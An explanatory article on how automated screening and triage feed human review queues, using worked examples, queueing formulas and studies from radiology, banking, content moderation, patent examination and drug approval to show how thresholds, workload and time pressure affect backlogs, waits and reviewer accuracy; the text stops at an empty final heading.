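# Human review queues and backlogs in AI-assisted screening and triage

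## How automated screening sends cases to human reviewers

Banks, hospitals, insurers, government agencies and online platforms receive more cases than their staff can read closely. A case may be a payment, a brain scan, a benefit claim or a post. Many of these organisations use software for a first pass, which scores or sorts every case before a person sees it. The software flags some cases as needing attention or action, and these wait in a review queue until a person decides them. When flagged cases arrive faster than people can decide them, the queue grows into a backlog.

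Engineers often call this arrangement "human in the loop". It is appealing because software handles the many easy cases and people spend their time on the ones that need judgement. Whether it works depends heavily on how rare the target cases are and how much time a reviewer has for each flag.

### Screening, triage and recommendation

Software at the front of a queue can do different jobs that people tend to describe with the same words. Screening determines which cases a person reviews. Triage determines the order in which people review cases, but they still review every one. Recommendations guide the reviewer's decision with a proposed verdict, a risk score or a mark on an image. A true case that screening clears is usually missed permanently, while one that triage ranks too low is reviewed late. A wrong recommendation does harm only if the reviewer follows it.

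The US federal rule on radiology triage software, which FindLaw reproduces, describes a device that notifies clinicians that a time-sensitive image is ready for review. The device does not remove cases from the reading queue or point to a location in the image. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Product Classification*, such software gives clinicians no output from its image analysis other than the triage notice. Software that makes recommendations falls under a separate rule, eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*. This software characterises a lesion, and the clinician makes the diagnosis. In *The clinician-AI interface*, McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2023) sorted 104 image-reading products that the FDA had cleared by October 2023 and found that 59% did triage. They found only one application in which software interpreted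 the exam without a clinician.

In practice, the difference between triage and a screen can come down to whether humans still read the cases that software tags as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women through German breast screening. The software tagged 56.7% of exams as normal, but radiologists could still read them. Among the 260,739 women whose exams at least one radiologist read with the software, radiologists recalled 1,905 whose exams were tagged normal, and 20 of those women had cancer. In the researchers' model, leaving the tagged exams unread would have spared 1,885 women a recall that found no cancer, but missed the 20 with cancer. The modelled detection rate was still 16.7% above that of the unassisted group, compared with 17.6% when radiologists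 read everything.

That looks like a good trade-off, with some reservations. Radiologists chose exam by exam whether to use the software, so the comparison depends on statistical adjustment. Some of the authors work for Vara, which makes the software. Neither count includes cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

Automated screening can also determine how many people review a case. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes MASAI, a large randomised trial in Swedish breast screening, in which the same software sent low-risk and intermediate-risk exams to one radiologist and high-risk exams to two, and gave the radiologists decision support. About 90% of exams went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

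Computer security teams use different terms again. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) use "screening" for all the work done on an alert. They distinguish filtering alerts before the queue, ordering them within it, grouping related alerts, and helping the analyst interpret them. Their "filtering" is screening in the narrow sense.

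### The path of one case

The software first gives each case a score, often an estimated probability that the case is the kind being screened for. In the simplest design, it flags cases that score above a single threshold for human review and clears the rest automatically.

Many pipelines have two thresholds. Cases below the lower one get an automatic "no", cases above the upper one get an automatic "yes", and people review those in between. Muric and Minton (2026) analyze this design in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. In their model, the lower threshold determines how many true cases are dismissed without human review, the upper threshold determines how many harmless cases are acted on automatically, and the distance between the thresholds determines the reviewers' workload.

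Their model also gives a rule for allocating limited review time. If a case has probability *p* of being true, the better of the two automatic decisions is wrong with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. Reviewing a case at 0.5 therefore prevents 0.5 errors on average, while reviewing one at 0.95 prevents 0.05. An organisation that weighs both kinds of error equally should send people the cases closest to 0.5. The rule assumes that cases scored 0.95 are true 95% of the time. It also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, though in practice they do.

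When a case reaches the front of the queue, a reviewer either accepts or overrides the software's flag or recommendation. Reviewers escalate difficult cases to a specialist or a more senior colleague. The person affected may then be able to appeal. Appeals can correct mistaken actions but rarely mistaken inaction, because people seldom contest being left alone.

The same path looks different from one field to the next:

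- **A bank's transaction alerts.** Monitoring software checks payments against rules and customer profiles, and an investigator looks into each alert and may recommend a report to the authorities. A final decision maker then settles the matter, which the FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, part of the manual that US bank regulators write for their examiners, calls "an inherently subjective judgment". The bank may not tell the customer about a report, so the customer has nothing to appeal.
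- **A radiology worklist.** Software checks new head scans for bleeding and moves suspicious ones up the list, and a radiologist reads them all. In one deployment that El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, cite, the median time to detect a bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. They add that such gains depend on how a hospital sets up its workflow and do not always carry over to the next one.
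- **A reported social media post.** Meta lets software settle some user reports alone and ranks what goes to people by severity, speed of spread and likelihood of a violation. Under the process in Meta's *How review teams work*, a reviewer with the right language and subject knowledge decides the unclear cases and can pass them to policy specialists. The author of a removed post can appeal.

Content moderation on platforms has used a two-threshold pipeline for years. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes software that removed posts when a violation was nearly certain and ranked less certain cases for staff to review.

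### Base rate, sensitivity, specificity and precision

Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 cases a day and 100 of them are true cases, the kind it is looking for. The base rate, the share of cases that are true cases, is therefore 1%. The software takes no action by itself, so every case it flags goes to a human reviewer.

Suppose an automated first pass screens 10,000 cases a day, of which 100 are true. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, so at 90% sensitivity it flags 90 and misses 10. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it clears, so at 95% specificity it clears 9,405 of the 9,900 harmless cases and flags the other 495. Reviewers therefore receive 585 flags a day. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are true, is about 15%. No human reviews the remaining 9,415 cases, which include the 10 true cases that the first pass missed.

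Newcomers usually expect better from a system with figures of 90% and 95%. The trouble is that harmless cases outnumber true ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group swamps a high success rate on the small one. Written out:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

If the base rate falls to 0.1% and the software stays the same, the first pass catches 9 true cases a day and still flags about 500 harmless ones, for a precision under 2%. The number of true cases has fallen by 90%, but the reviewers' workload has fallen by only 13%. Base rates are even lower in security operations. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At the example's error rates, 10,000 alerts would include one real attack and produce about 500 false flags.

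Specificity affects the workload just as much, since each percentage point lost adds 99 harmless cases a day to the review queue. An autonomous system for detecting diabetic eye disease reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity in a trial of 900 people (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). A first pass with those values would flag about 1,008 cases on the 10,000-case day, instead of 585.

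Real programmes do come close to the example's 15%. In the German breast-screening study, 41.9 of every 1,000 women were recalled, and 14.9% of those recalled had cancer. Radiologists decided on the recalls after a consensus conference, so the figure reflects the whole programme more than the software. The evidence for banks is weaker. According to a paper on the website of Swift, the interbank messaging network, roughly 70% to 95% of monitoring alerts are false positives, though such data are difficult to collate.

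Sensitivity is much harder to measure than precision, because it requires finding the cases that screening missed. The MASAI researchers counted cancers that surfaced between screening rounds. With software support, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and another 1.55 per 1,000 appeared between rounds, which gives a sensitivity of 80.5%. Sensitivity was 73.8% without software support, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The results with software support describe software and radiologists working together.

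In the 10,000-case pipeline, human review cannot raise the share of true cases caught above 90%. Reviewers see only flagged cases, so they can remove false flags but cannot recover the 10 true cases that the first pass cleared. If they wrongly dismiss 9 of the 90 true flags, the pipeline catches 81 of the 100 true cases.

### What moving the threshold does

An organisation that gets too many flags can raise the threshold without changing the software. The higher setting might, for example, have 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity.

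| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 95% | 97% |
| Flags per day | 585 | 377 |
| True cases flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Harmless cases flagged | 495 | 297 |
| True cases missed | 10 | 20 |
| Precision | 15% | 21% |

The queue shrinks by 36%, but the number of missed cases doubles from 10 to 20. A manager who tracks only the queue's size and precision would see both improve and not notice the additional misses, because nobody reviews the cleared cases.

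Of the 208 flags that disappear at the higher threshold, ten were true, so keeping the lower threshold means checking about 21 additional cases to find one more true one. That is surely worth it for brain bleeds but probably not for spam. The software can't determine which threshold is better, because that depends on how much harm a miss does and how valuable reviewers' time is.

Staffing levels can end up determining the thresholds for human review. In Muric and Minton's framework, the review budget is fixed and the thresholds are calculated from it. This makes sense for an organisation that has already decided how many reviewers it should employ. But if a bank sets its threshold by headcount, its hiring determines how much money laundering it detects. Under the FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, which US bank regulators use in Bank Secrecy Act examinations,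 the volume of alerts "should not be tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels".

Thresholds also become outdated when the population being screened or its behavior changes. El Rai and colleagues point out that a radiology system trained on patients with a high rate of disease will produce excess false positives where the disease is rarer, so the hospital has to recalibrate it. In banking, people adapt to the thresholds. The FFIEC gives the example of a filter that catches only daily cash transactions above $10,000, although people who want to avoid reporting commonly keep their transactions slightly below that amount.

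### Why organisations keep a human step

In many pipelines, low precision is reason enough to send flagged cases to human reviewers. If the organisation in the example acted on every flag automatically, it would make 495 wrong decisions a day and 90 right ones. Errors like these can close a customer's account, put a patient through a needless biopsy or remove a user's post. Meta admits in *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* that false positives occur and that some content is wrongly set for removal.

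Reviewers can also find out things that the score leaves out. An inheritance or a house sale can trigger a bank's software by putting an unusual sum into an account, but a quick check of the customer's circumstances explains it. US rules allow for this by starting the 30-day deadline for filing a report once a review has concluded that the transaction is suspicious, rather than when the software flags it. On social media, whether a remark is bullying often depends on the relationship between two people, and the same word can be a slur from one speaker and a self-description from another.

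Some organisations keep a human reviewer because the law requires one for certain decisions. Others want someone to be accountable for the decision if the affected person objects. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, describes a phased move to AI-first enforcement, but people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

Meta also uses reviewers' decisions to train its software, so a reviewer's mistake on one case can affect how the automated first pass scores later ones.

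## Why backlogs grow and how long cases wait

The first pass in the example flags 585 of its 10,000 cases each day. Suppose ten people review those flags, each spending 9.6 minutes on a case and finishing 50 in an eight-hour day. Together they finish 500, so the queue grows by 85 cases a day. After 30 working days, 2,550 cases are waiting, and a new arrival has about five working days of work ahead of it.

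The backlog grows because the organisation completes 85 fewer reviews each day than it needs to, not because cases surged or reviewers are slow. It can stop the growth by raising the threshold, hiring two more reviewers, or cutting the time per case to 8.2 minutes. These options lead to different levels of utilisation, which is the review time needed for arriving cases divided by the review time available.

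| | Flags per day | Reviews possible per day | Utilisation | Working days to clear 2,550 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 585 | 500 | 117% | never |
| Higher threshold | 377 | 500 | 75% | 21 |
| Two more reviewers | 585 | 600 | 97.5% | 170 |
| 8.2 minutes per case | 585 | 585 | 100% | never |

Raising the threshold clears the queue in about a month but causes ten more missed cases a day, or roughly 200 by the time the queue is empty. Hiring two reviewers adds no misses at the first pass, but clearing the queue takes about eight months because the larger team can review only 15 old cases a day on top of the new ones. An organisation needs more people to clear a backlog than it would have needed to prevent it.

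Cutting review time to 8.2 minutes per case stops the backlog from growing but doesn't reduce the 2,550 cases already waiting. To clear them in 30 days, the team would have to finish 670 cases a day, at about 7.2 minutes each. Reviews can get faster without any manager deciding on it, because the change needs no budget or announcement.

Security teams often leave alerts unread. According to Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, enterprises receive more than 3,000 security alerts a day, and two-thirds of security operations teams in a 2025 survey by the training organisation SANS could not keep pace. In many organisations, nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. Leaving alerts unread shortens the queue, as raising the threshold does, but without anyone choosing which cases to drop.

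### Utilisation, stability and Little's law

In symbols, utilisation is

ρ = λ × m ÷ C

where λ is the number of cases arriving per day, m is the average review time per case and C is the review time available per day. The example has 585 × 9.6 = 5,616 minutes of work arriving and 4,800 minutes to do it in, so ρ is 1.17.

A queue is stable if its length settles around a finite average, which requires utilisation (ρ) to be below 1. If arrivals vary from hour to hour, a queue at exactly 100% utilisation is unstable, because reviewers cannot save idle time for busy hours. At 8.2 minutes per case, the team's capacity only matches the average workload, so it cannot make up the time lost in quiet spells.

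Under Little's law, the average number of cases waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait, or L = λW. The wait is therefore the queue divided by the number of cases the team finishes per day, which gives the 5.1 days above (2,550 ÷ 500). The law applies to long-run averages in a stable queue, but in a growing queue the same division gives the wait of the newest case, provided that reviewers take cases in order and keep up their pace. A manager can thus estimate the wait from two counts, without timing any case. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes capping the hours that an institution spends on review. The cap would limit the reviewers' load but not the backlog, so the wait could grow without limit.

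In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) prove a general version of the ten reviewers' dilemma. In their model, software scores each case for risk and either decides it or sends it to a team of fixed size. The organisation limits the loss it will accept from automatic errors, and this limit sets a minimum number of cases that people must review. If that number exceeds what the team can handle on average, either the queue grows without end or the organisation breaks its own limit, whatever routing rule it uses. To avoid both, it has to hire more people or turn cases away at the source.

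With enough capacity, the best policy in the model is to raise the threshold for sending a case to a person as the queue lengthens. Each case sent to a person takes reviewer time and delays every case behind it, which matters more when the queue is long. So when the queue is long, the software should decide some cases that a person would otherwise have reviewed. That may be efficient, but two people with identical cases can then get different treatment because they applied at different times.

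Backlogs can also build up when a team has enough capacity on average. Wang and Rachev model software whose reliability drifts, for instance because the cases have changed since its training. When reliability falls, more cases need human review. Suppose 400 cases a day need review in normal times and 700 in bad spells, which take up a fifth of the year. The average is 460 a day, so a team that can review 500 can keep up over the long run. But a bad spell of ten working days still adds 2,000 cases to the queue, and the team needs 20 normal days to clear them.

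The proof assumes that reviewers always work at the same speed and that their decisions cost money but are never wrong. In a real office, reviewers can speed up. The queue then stays finite and the limit on automatic errors holds, but the reviewers make more errors, which the model does not account for.

### Why cases wait even when there is enough capacity

A team with spare capacity still has a queue, because cases arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. The standard result for this is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which gives the average wait before a reviewer opens a case:

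W = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × m

The average wait is the average review time multiplied by a congestion factor and a variability factor. The variability factor depends on c², the variance of review times divided by the square of their average. If every case takes the same time, c² is 0 and the variability factor is one half. If review times follow an exponential distribution, with most cases short and some long, c² and the variability factor are both 1. A few very long cases raise both further.

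The congestion factor, ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), rises slowly, then steeply. It is 4 at 80% utilisation, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. For a single reviewer who needs 9.6 minutes a case, with c² at 1, the average wait is 38 minutes at 80%, 86 minutes at 90% and about three hours at 95%. Raising utilisation from 90% to 95% completes about 6% more cases but roughly doubles the wait.

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate and that one reviewer takes them in order. Waits are much shorter when a team shares a queue. Twelve reviewers together finish a case every 48 seconds. If they are treated as one very fast reviewer, the formula gives an average wait of only about half an hour at 97.5% utilisation.

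Hiring two people keeps the wait at half an hour only while nothing goes wrong. When one of the twelve reviewers is ill, the team can do 550 cases a day, so utilisation rises to 106% and the queue grows by 35 a day. At full strength the team has only 15 reviews a day to spare, so it needs more than two full days to recover from each day of absence. Arrivals also vary, and if flags come in independently, roughly one day in four brings more than 600, the full team's daily capacity.

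### When AI help saves time and lengthens the wait

Up to this point, a reviewer's work on a case has ended with the decision. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, add the cases that come back. They model a team that can do a task by hand or check a draft or recommendation from AI, and they have in mind insurance claims, medical triage and content moderation as well as office work. On the AI route, a person spends some time checking. With some probability an error escapes the check, and the same team later has to put it right. The average time per task is therefore

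τ_A = r + p × μ

where r is the checking time, p is the probability that an error escapes and μ is the average time needed to repair one.

In their illustration, a task done by hand takes 1 hour on average and varies little, with c² at 0.10. On the AI route, checking takes half an hour and 15% of tasks return, each needing about 2.3 hours of repair. The average falls to 0.85 hours, but c² rises to 1.25, because most tasks are over in half an hour and a few take several hours. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula then gives these waits for a team that can supply one hour of work per hour:

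| Tasks arriving per hour | Utilisation by hand | Wait by hand | Utilisation with AI | Wait with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.55 hours | 42.5% | 0.71 hours |
| 0.76 | 76% | 1.75 hours | 65% | 1.75 hours |
| 0.9 | 90% | 4.95 hours | 76.5% | 3.11 hours |

At 0.5 tasks per hour, AI shortens the average task by 15% but lengthens the average wait by 29%. The queue is already short, so lower utilisation helps little, while an occasional long repair delays every task behind it. At 0.9 tasks per hour, the team working by hand is close to overload, and reducing the load matters more than the added variability. The average wait is the same with or without AI at about 0.76 tasks per hour.

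Bartolucci and Vivo turn this into a test that an organisation could run before deployment, using the time saved and the current utilisation to calculate the most variability that AI can add without lengthening the wait. With a 15% saving, the limit on c² is about 0.75 at 50% utilisation and about 2.6 at 90%. The illustration's value of 1.25 is above the limit at 50% utilisation but below it at 90%.

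In this illustration, the longer wait adds little to the total time. The table counts only the time before work on a task begins. With the work itself and any repairs included, the total is 1.55 hours by hand and 1.56 with AI when 0.5 tasks arrive per hour, and AI is at most about a minute slower at any arrival rate. The penalty would grow if errors were rarer but took longer to repair. The figures were chosen for illustration and do not come from a workplace. The test also depends on c², which is hard to measure because it is driven by rare cases that may return months later. The model does show that time saved per task is a poor guide to time saved in the queue. It holds checking time fixed for this comparison, although Bartolucci and Vivo also derive that reviewers with a crowded queue will rationally check less.

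An overloaded team faces a different question, because without AI its wait has no finite average at all. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI stabilises such a queue only if the share of tasks on the AI route, x, is large enough:

x > (λτ_H − C) ÷ (λ(τ_H − τ_A))

Here τ_H is the average time a task takes by hand. The numerator is the excess work, and the denominator is the work that AI would save if it handled every task. The formula applies only if the AI route, including repairs, takes less human time than working by hand, and the team can keep up when every task goes through AI.

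The illustration's 15% saving would be only just enough for the ten reviewers at 117% utilisation. About 97% of their cases would have to take the AI route to bring utilisation down to 100%, and moving every case would bring it down only to 99.5%. A team at 110% would need to move 61% of its cases. Above roughly 118%, the saving would be too small even if every case took the AI route.

Leaving out repair time can easily make this sum wrong. A manager who logged only the checking time in the illustration would see tasks taking 30 minutes instead of 60 and conclude that capacity had doubled, when the real saving is nine minutes per task. The same mistake happens when customers, auditors or another department deal with the errors, because the team's log doesn't include their time.

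### Taking urgent cases first

Triage changes how long each patient waits but not the total amount of work. If flagged and unflagged cases take equally long to review, the average wait over all cases stays the same, so any time saved for one patient is added to the waits of others.

Suppose a radiologist needs 10 minutes per scan on average, with c² at 1, and is busy 90% of the time. Scans wait 90 minutes on average if the radiologist reads them in order of arrival. If software flags one scan in nine and the radiologist reads flagged scans first, after finishing the scan in hand, flagged scans wait an average of 10 minutes and unflagged scans wait 100. This seems well worthwhile, because flagged scans wait 80 minutes less and the rest wait only 10 minutes more.

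Unflagged scans wait longer as the software flags more. If it flags half of all scans, the flagged ones wait 16 minutes and the rest, including any urgent scans it missed, wait 164. Flagging also saves less time when the queue is short. At 50% utilisation, patients wait only 10 minutes without flagging, and a flag saves about five.

AI triage can delay the urgent cases it misses. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (2020), Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues at a Hamburg university hospital timed the arrival and reporting of 1,408 X-rays and simulated about a million more. In the simulation, a neural network looked for eight findings and sorted the worklist by urgency. The average wait for a report on a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that can kill quickly, fell from 80 minutes to 36. The longest wait rose from 890 minutes to 1,178 because the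 network missed 18% of these cases and moved them towards the back of the list. The average wait for normal X-rays rose from 80 minutes to 114.

The researchers tried two remedies. Setting the network to miss only 5% of pneumothoraces raised the longest time further, to 1,293 minutes, presumably because the few remaining misses now waited behind many more false alarms. Moving any X-ray to the front once it had waited a set time cut the longest time to 979 minutes, still above the 890 minutes of first-come reading, and added only three minutes to the average time for a pneumothorax.

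Hospitals now often run several AI triage products at once, and the FDA has cleared more than 87. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), by FDA researchers, models a single product and compares reading images in order of arrival with reading flagged images first. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extends that work to several products and diseases. Its simulations of 10,000 patients, each repeated 1,000 times, mostly agreed with queueing formulas to within 10%.

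In one example, a radiologist reads brain scans for three emergencies: a blocked large artery, a subdural bleed and a subarachnoid bleed. Software that flags only blocked arteries shortens the wait for those patients but lengthens it for patients with a subdural bleed. When the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, the software saves patients with blocked arteries the most time if it wrongly flags about 20% of scans without a blockage. Patients with a subdural bleed then wait up to 15 minutes longer. If the software wrongly flags more than that, their added wait rises to about 50 minutes, and patients with blocked arteries save less time.

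Adding software for subdural bleeds solves that problem, but patients with a subarachnoid bleed, for whom the simulated hospital has no software, then wait considerably longer than before. Mastrianni and colleagues had ranked subarachnoid bleeds as more urgent than subdural ones in a hypothetical ranking. The reading order therefore depends on which software the hospital has bought as much as on what patients need. The delay is smaller when the subdural software has a high false-positive rate, because it flags some subarachnoid bleeds by mistake and moves them up. The simulated hospital had only one radiologist, and nobody has yet checked the model with several products against a real reading room.

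### What hospitals measured

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) provides a real-world check of the single-product model. It examined 11,252 chest scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, at one academic hospital before and after the hospital installed triage software. For patients who had a clot, the average time from scan to first report fell from 68.9 minutes to 46.7 during working hours. Outside working hours it fell from 44.8 minutes to 42.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

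Queueing explains the contrast. These radiologists received a new examination of any type every 2.2 minutes in working hours and every 3.2 minutes outside them. With three radiologists on duty and an average reading time of about 6.2 minutes, utilisation was about 95% in working hours, which gives a congestion factor of roughly 18, and 64% at other times, which gives a factor below 2. The researchers' model predicted savings of 29.6 minutes in working hours and 2.1 minutes outside them, close to what they observed. It also predicted that a fourth radiologist would have reduced the working-hours saving almost to zero, because there would have been hardly any queue left to reorder.

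That last result depends on how many radiologists the model assumes. The records did not show how many were available, and staff put the usual number at three or four. With four, the model's daytime prediction would have been wrong. The researchers also had to drop 5,327 scans, about a third of those they had found, because the hand-entered scan time was later than the report time. And because the study compared two periods between 2018 and 2022, other changes at the hospital could also have affected the result. Still, if the time saved depends on load, that would explain much of the disagreement among earlier studies of the same kind of software, some of which found clear savings and others none.

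Waiting time also depends on how the software flags a case. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (2026) cites Momin and colleagues' review of 38 studies, in which software that reordered the worklist cut turnaround time by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for software that only displayed a notification. The average saving for bleeding in the brain was 4.3 minutes, so the fall from 512 minutes to 19 that El Rai and colleagues cite is far from typical.

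A Singapore study, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), found much larger time savings. Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. After a four-week break, they reported the same X-rays from a list that AI had sorted by urgency, using a tool that drafted the reports. Median turnaround fell from 676 minutes to 56, and from 563 to 19 for the 28 critical X-rays.

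Sorting can explain very little of this reduction. Normal X-rays, which were sent to the back of the queue, also came out 90% sooner, and reordering alone cannot speed up every class. The drafting tool cut the median time per report from 2 minutes to about half a minute. If the X-rays were split evenly, each radiologist had about 132, so saving a minute and a half on each would shorten a session by about three hours, but average turnaround fell by 13 hours. Turnaround was measured from the start of a reporting session, not from the patient's scan, and the unaided sessions probably included long stretches of other work. Comparing X-rays within each session shows the effect of sorting better. In the second session, the median critical X-ray was finished 45 minutes before the median normal one, while in the first, urgency made no significant difference.

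The strongest test of reordering alone is the LungIMPACT trial in England, reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The trial analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five hospital trusts. Software marked up every X-ray, and on randomly chosen days it also flagged suspicious ones in the worklist so that staff could report them first. The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34.1.

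Prioritisation did not shorten the later waits for a CT scan, a diagnosis or treatment. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days with and without prioritisation, and 8 days in both groups when the researchers counted only scans within two weeks of the X-ray. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance among the 558 patients who had cancer.

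Woznitza and colleagues suggest that the hospitals lacked the capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests. A patient whose X-ray is read 13 hours sooner still has to wait for a CT scan, and the typical wait in England was 15 days in April 2025. Members of the same team had earlier tried having a radiographer read the X-ray immediately and send suspicious cases for a CT scan the same day. Under this arrangement, the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

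## What happens to accuracy when reviewers speed up

The ten reviewers in the running example could stop their queue from growing by spending 8.2 minutes on a case instead of 9.6. The usual objection is that backlogs lower the quality of review. This assumes that a heavy load makes reviewers spend less time on each case, that less time leads to more errors, and that nobody catches the errors before they do harm. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. Reviewers might respond to a long queue by working late, the minutes they cut might not have improved accuracy, or a second check might correct the mistakes.

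The main field evidence comes from surgical wards, patent examiners, drug regulators and radiologists reading against the clock. None of these studies involved AI.

### How load changes the time per case

Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, followed 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients through one US teaching hospital between 2003 and 2006. They measured load as the share of the unit's beds in use, and adjusted for each patient's age, illnesses and type of operation. When load rose by 10%, stays shortened by about 20%, or more than two days off an average of 13. Because a busy unit might send people home early, the researchers also timed 17,000 trips by the porters who move patients, since porters can't leave a trip half done. They moved about 3% faster when load rose by 20%.

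The speed-up did not last. The researchers also measured overwork, meaning how far load had run above its usual level before a patient arrived. A week at one point above the usual level lengthened stays by about 2%, or six hours, and porters also slowed down after four busy hours. The effects of load and overwork are hard to separate because a busy day often follows a busy week. When the researchers left overwork out of the calculation, the effect of a 10% rise in load shrank from 20% to about 6%.

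So a team that has been behind for months may work more slowly than it did when the queue first grew. Waiting-time formulas that assume a fixed review time leave this out. A hospital ward is also an imperfect comparison for a review queue, because a shorter stay does not mean that a doctor spent less time examining the patient. Patent examination is a closer comparison.

### What examiners do with less time

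A patent examiner reads an application, searches for earlier inventions and decides whether the new one deserves protection. The US Patent and Trademark Office sets the hours allowed per application by technical field and pay grade. Each promotion cuts those hours by about 10% to 15%, roughly the cut that the ten reviewers would make. An examiner who climbs from grade 7 to grade 14 has about half as much time for each application.

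In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used these promotions as a natural experiment. They tracked individual examiners through more than a million applications disposed of between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners do not get easier cases. Some pay rises leave the allotted hours unchanged, which helps separate the effect of time from that of seniority.

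Frakes and Wasserman found that halving the time patent examiners had to review applications raised the share they granted by 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions and rejected fewer applications for obviousness. Those rejections take the longest because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents.

A higher grant rate counts as a loss of accuracy only if the additional patents were undeserved. To test this, the researchers checked whether the same inventions were also granted patents in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application. After the time cuts, inventors with US patents succeeded there less often. This evidence is indirect because nobody re-examined the US decisions, but it is consistent with the drop in searching.

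Under time pressure, patent examiners err towards granting because the law makes refusing more work. An examiner who cannot state a reason for refusal must grant the patent, and a grant needs almost no written justification. A weak refusal only leads to a reply from the applicant and more work later.

In other review queues too, one decision is quicker to make than the others, and it matters which one. In the 10,000-case example, a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right about 85% of the time but would miss every true case. A manager looking only at the share of correct decisions might not be alarmed.

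### Decisions made against a deadline

In drug approval, time pressure comes at the end of a review. In 1992 the US Congress allowed the FDA to collect fees from drug makers to pay for more staff, and attached target times for decisions. The targets are six months for the drugs that patients need most and, since 1997, ten months for most others. Congress links the renewal of the fees to the agency's record of meeting the targets.

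Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that drug approvals piled up just before the deadlines Congress set for the FDA, and that drugs approved then later had more market withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. An earlier study led by Carpenter covered 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004, 97 of them within two months of the deadline. Of those 97, 14% later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the other 216, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To Have Safety Problems Later*.

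Those percentages amount to about 14 drugs against 7, so a handful of cases could change the ratio substantially. The difficult applications may also be the ones still undecided as the deadline approaches, in which case those drugs would have had more problems at any review speed. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching similar drugs, but could not randomise deadlines. FDA officials disputed the earlier study, and Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli challenged the 2012 one in *Time Enough for Safety*.

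If the effect is real, the damage seems to come late in the review. After studying records of the FDA's advisory committees, Carpenter and colleagues suspected that staff short of time skimp on final deliberation, warning labels and plans for managing known risks. They also accept that deadlines may do more good than harm, because patients get useful drugs sooner.

A small 2015 pilot study by Sokolovskaya and colleagues tested reading speed more directly. Five radiologists read abdominal CT scans at their normal pace and at about twice that pace, and the rate of major misses rose from 10% to about 27%. Most errors in radiology are of a kind that haste could plausibly make worse. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* (Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an older classification in which 42% of errors were abnormalities that were visible in hindsight but that the reader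 overlooked. In another 22%, the reader found one abnormality and missed others.

### Whether anyone catches the errors

In all of these settings, mistakes surfaced late or somewhere else. Safety warnings on drugs came years after approval, and researchers found the doubtful US patents only by comparing them with decisions in Europe and Japan. Carpenter and colleagues explain that an agency might tolerate this because a missed deadline is visible and quickly penalized, while a poor decision is hard to measure and damages the agency's reputation slowly, if at all.

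Organisations can overlook such errors even when they lose money from them. Powell, Savin and Savva (2012), in *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement*, studied the trauma department of a large city hospital, where physicians record the severity of each patient's condition at discharge. Physicians with heavier workloads gave fewer patients the "high-severity" status, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. According to Savin, that status brings the hospital 27.8% more money on average, so the hospital had a clear reason to correct incomplete paperwork.

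If a reviewer wrongly dismisses a true flag, the case leaves the queue looking just like a correct dismissal. Someone has to re-examine a sample of closed cases to find the mistake, and a team with a backlog has little time to do so.

### Time pressure with AI advice on the screen

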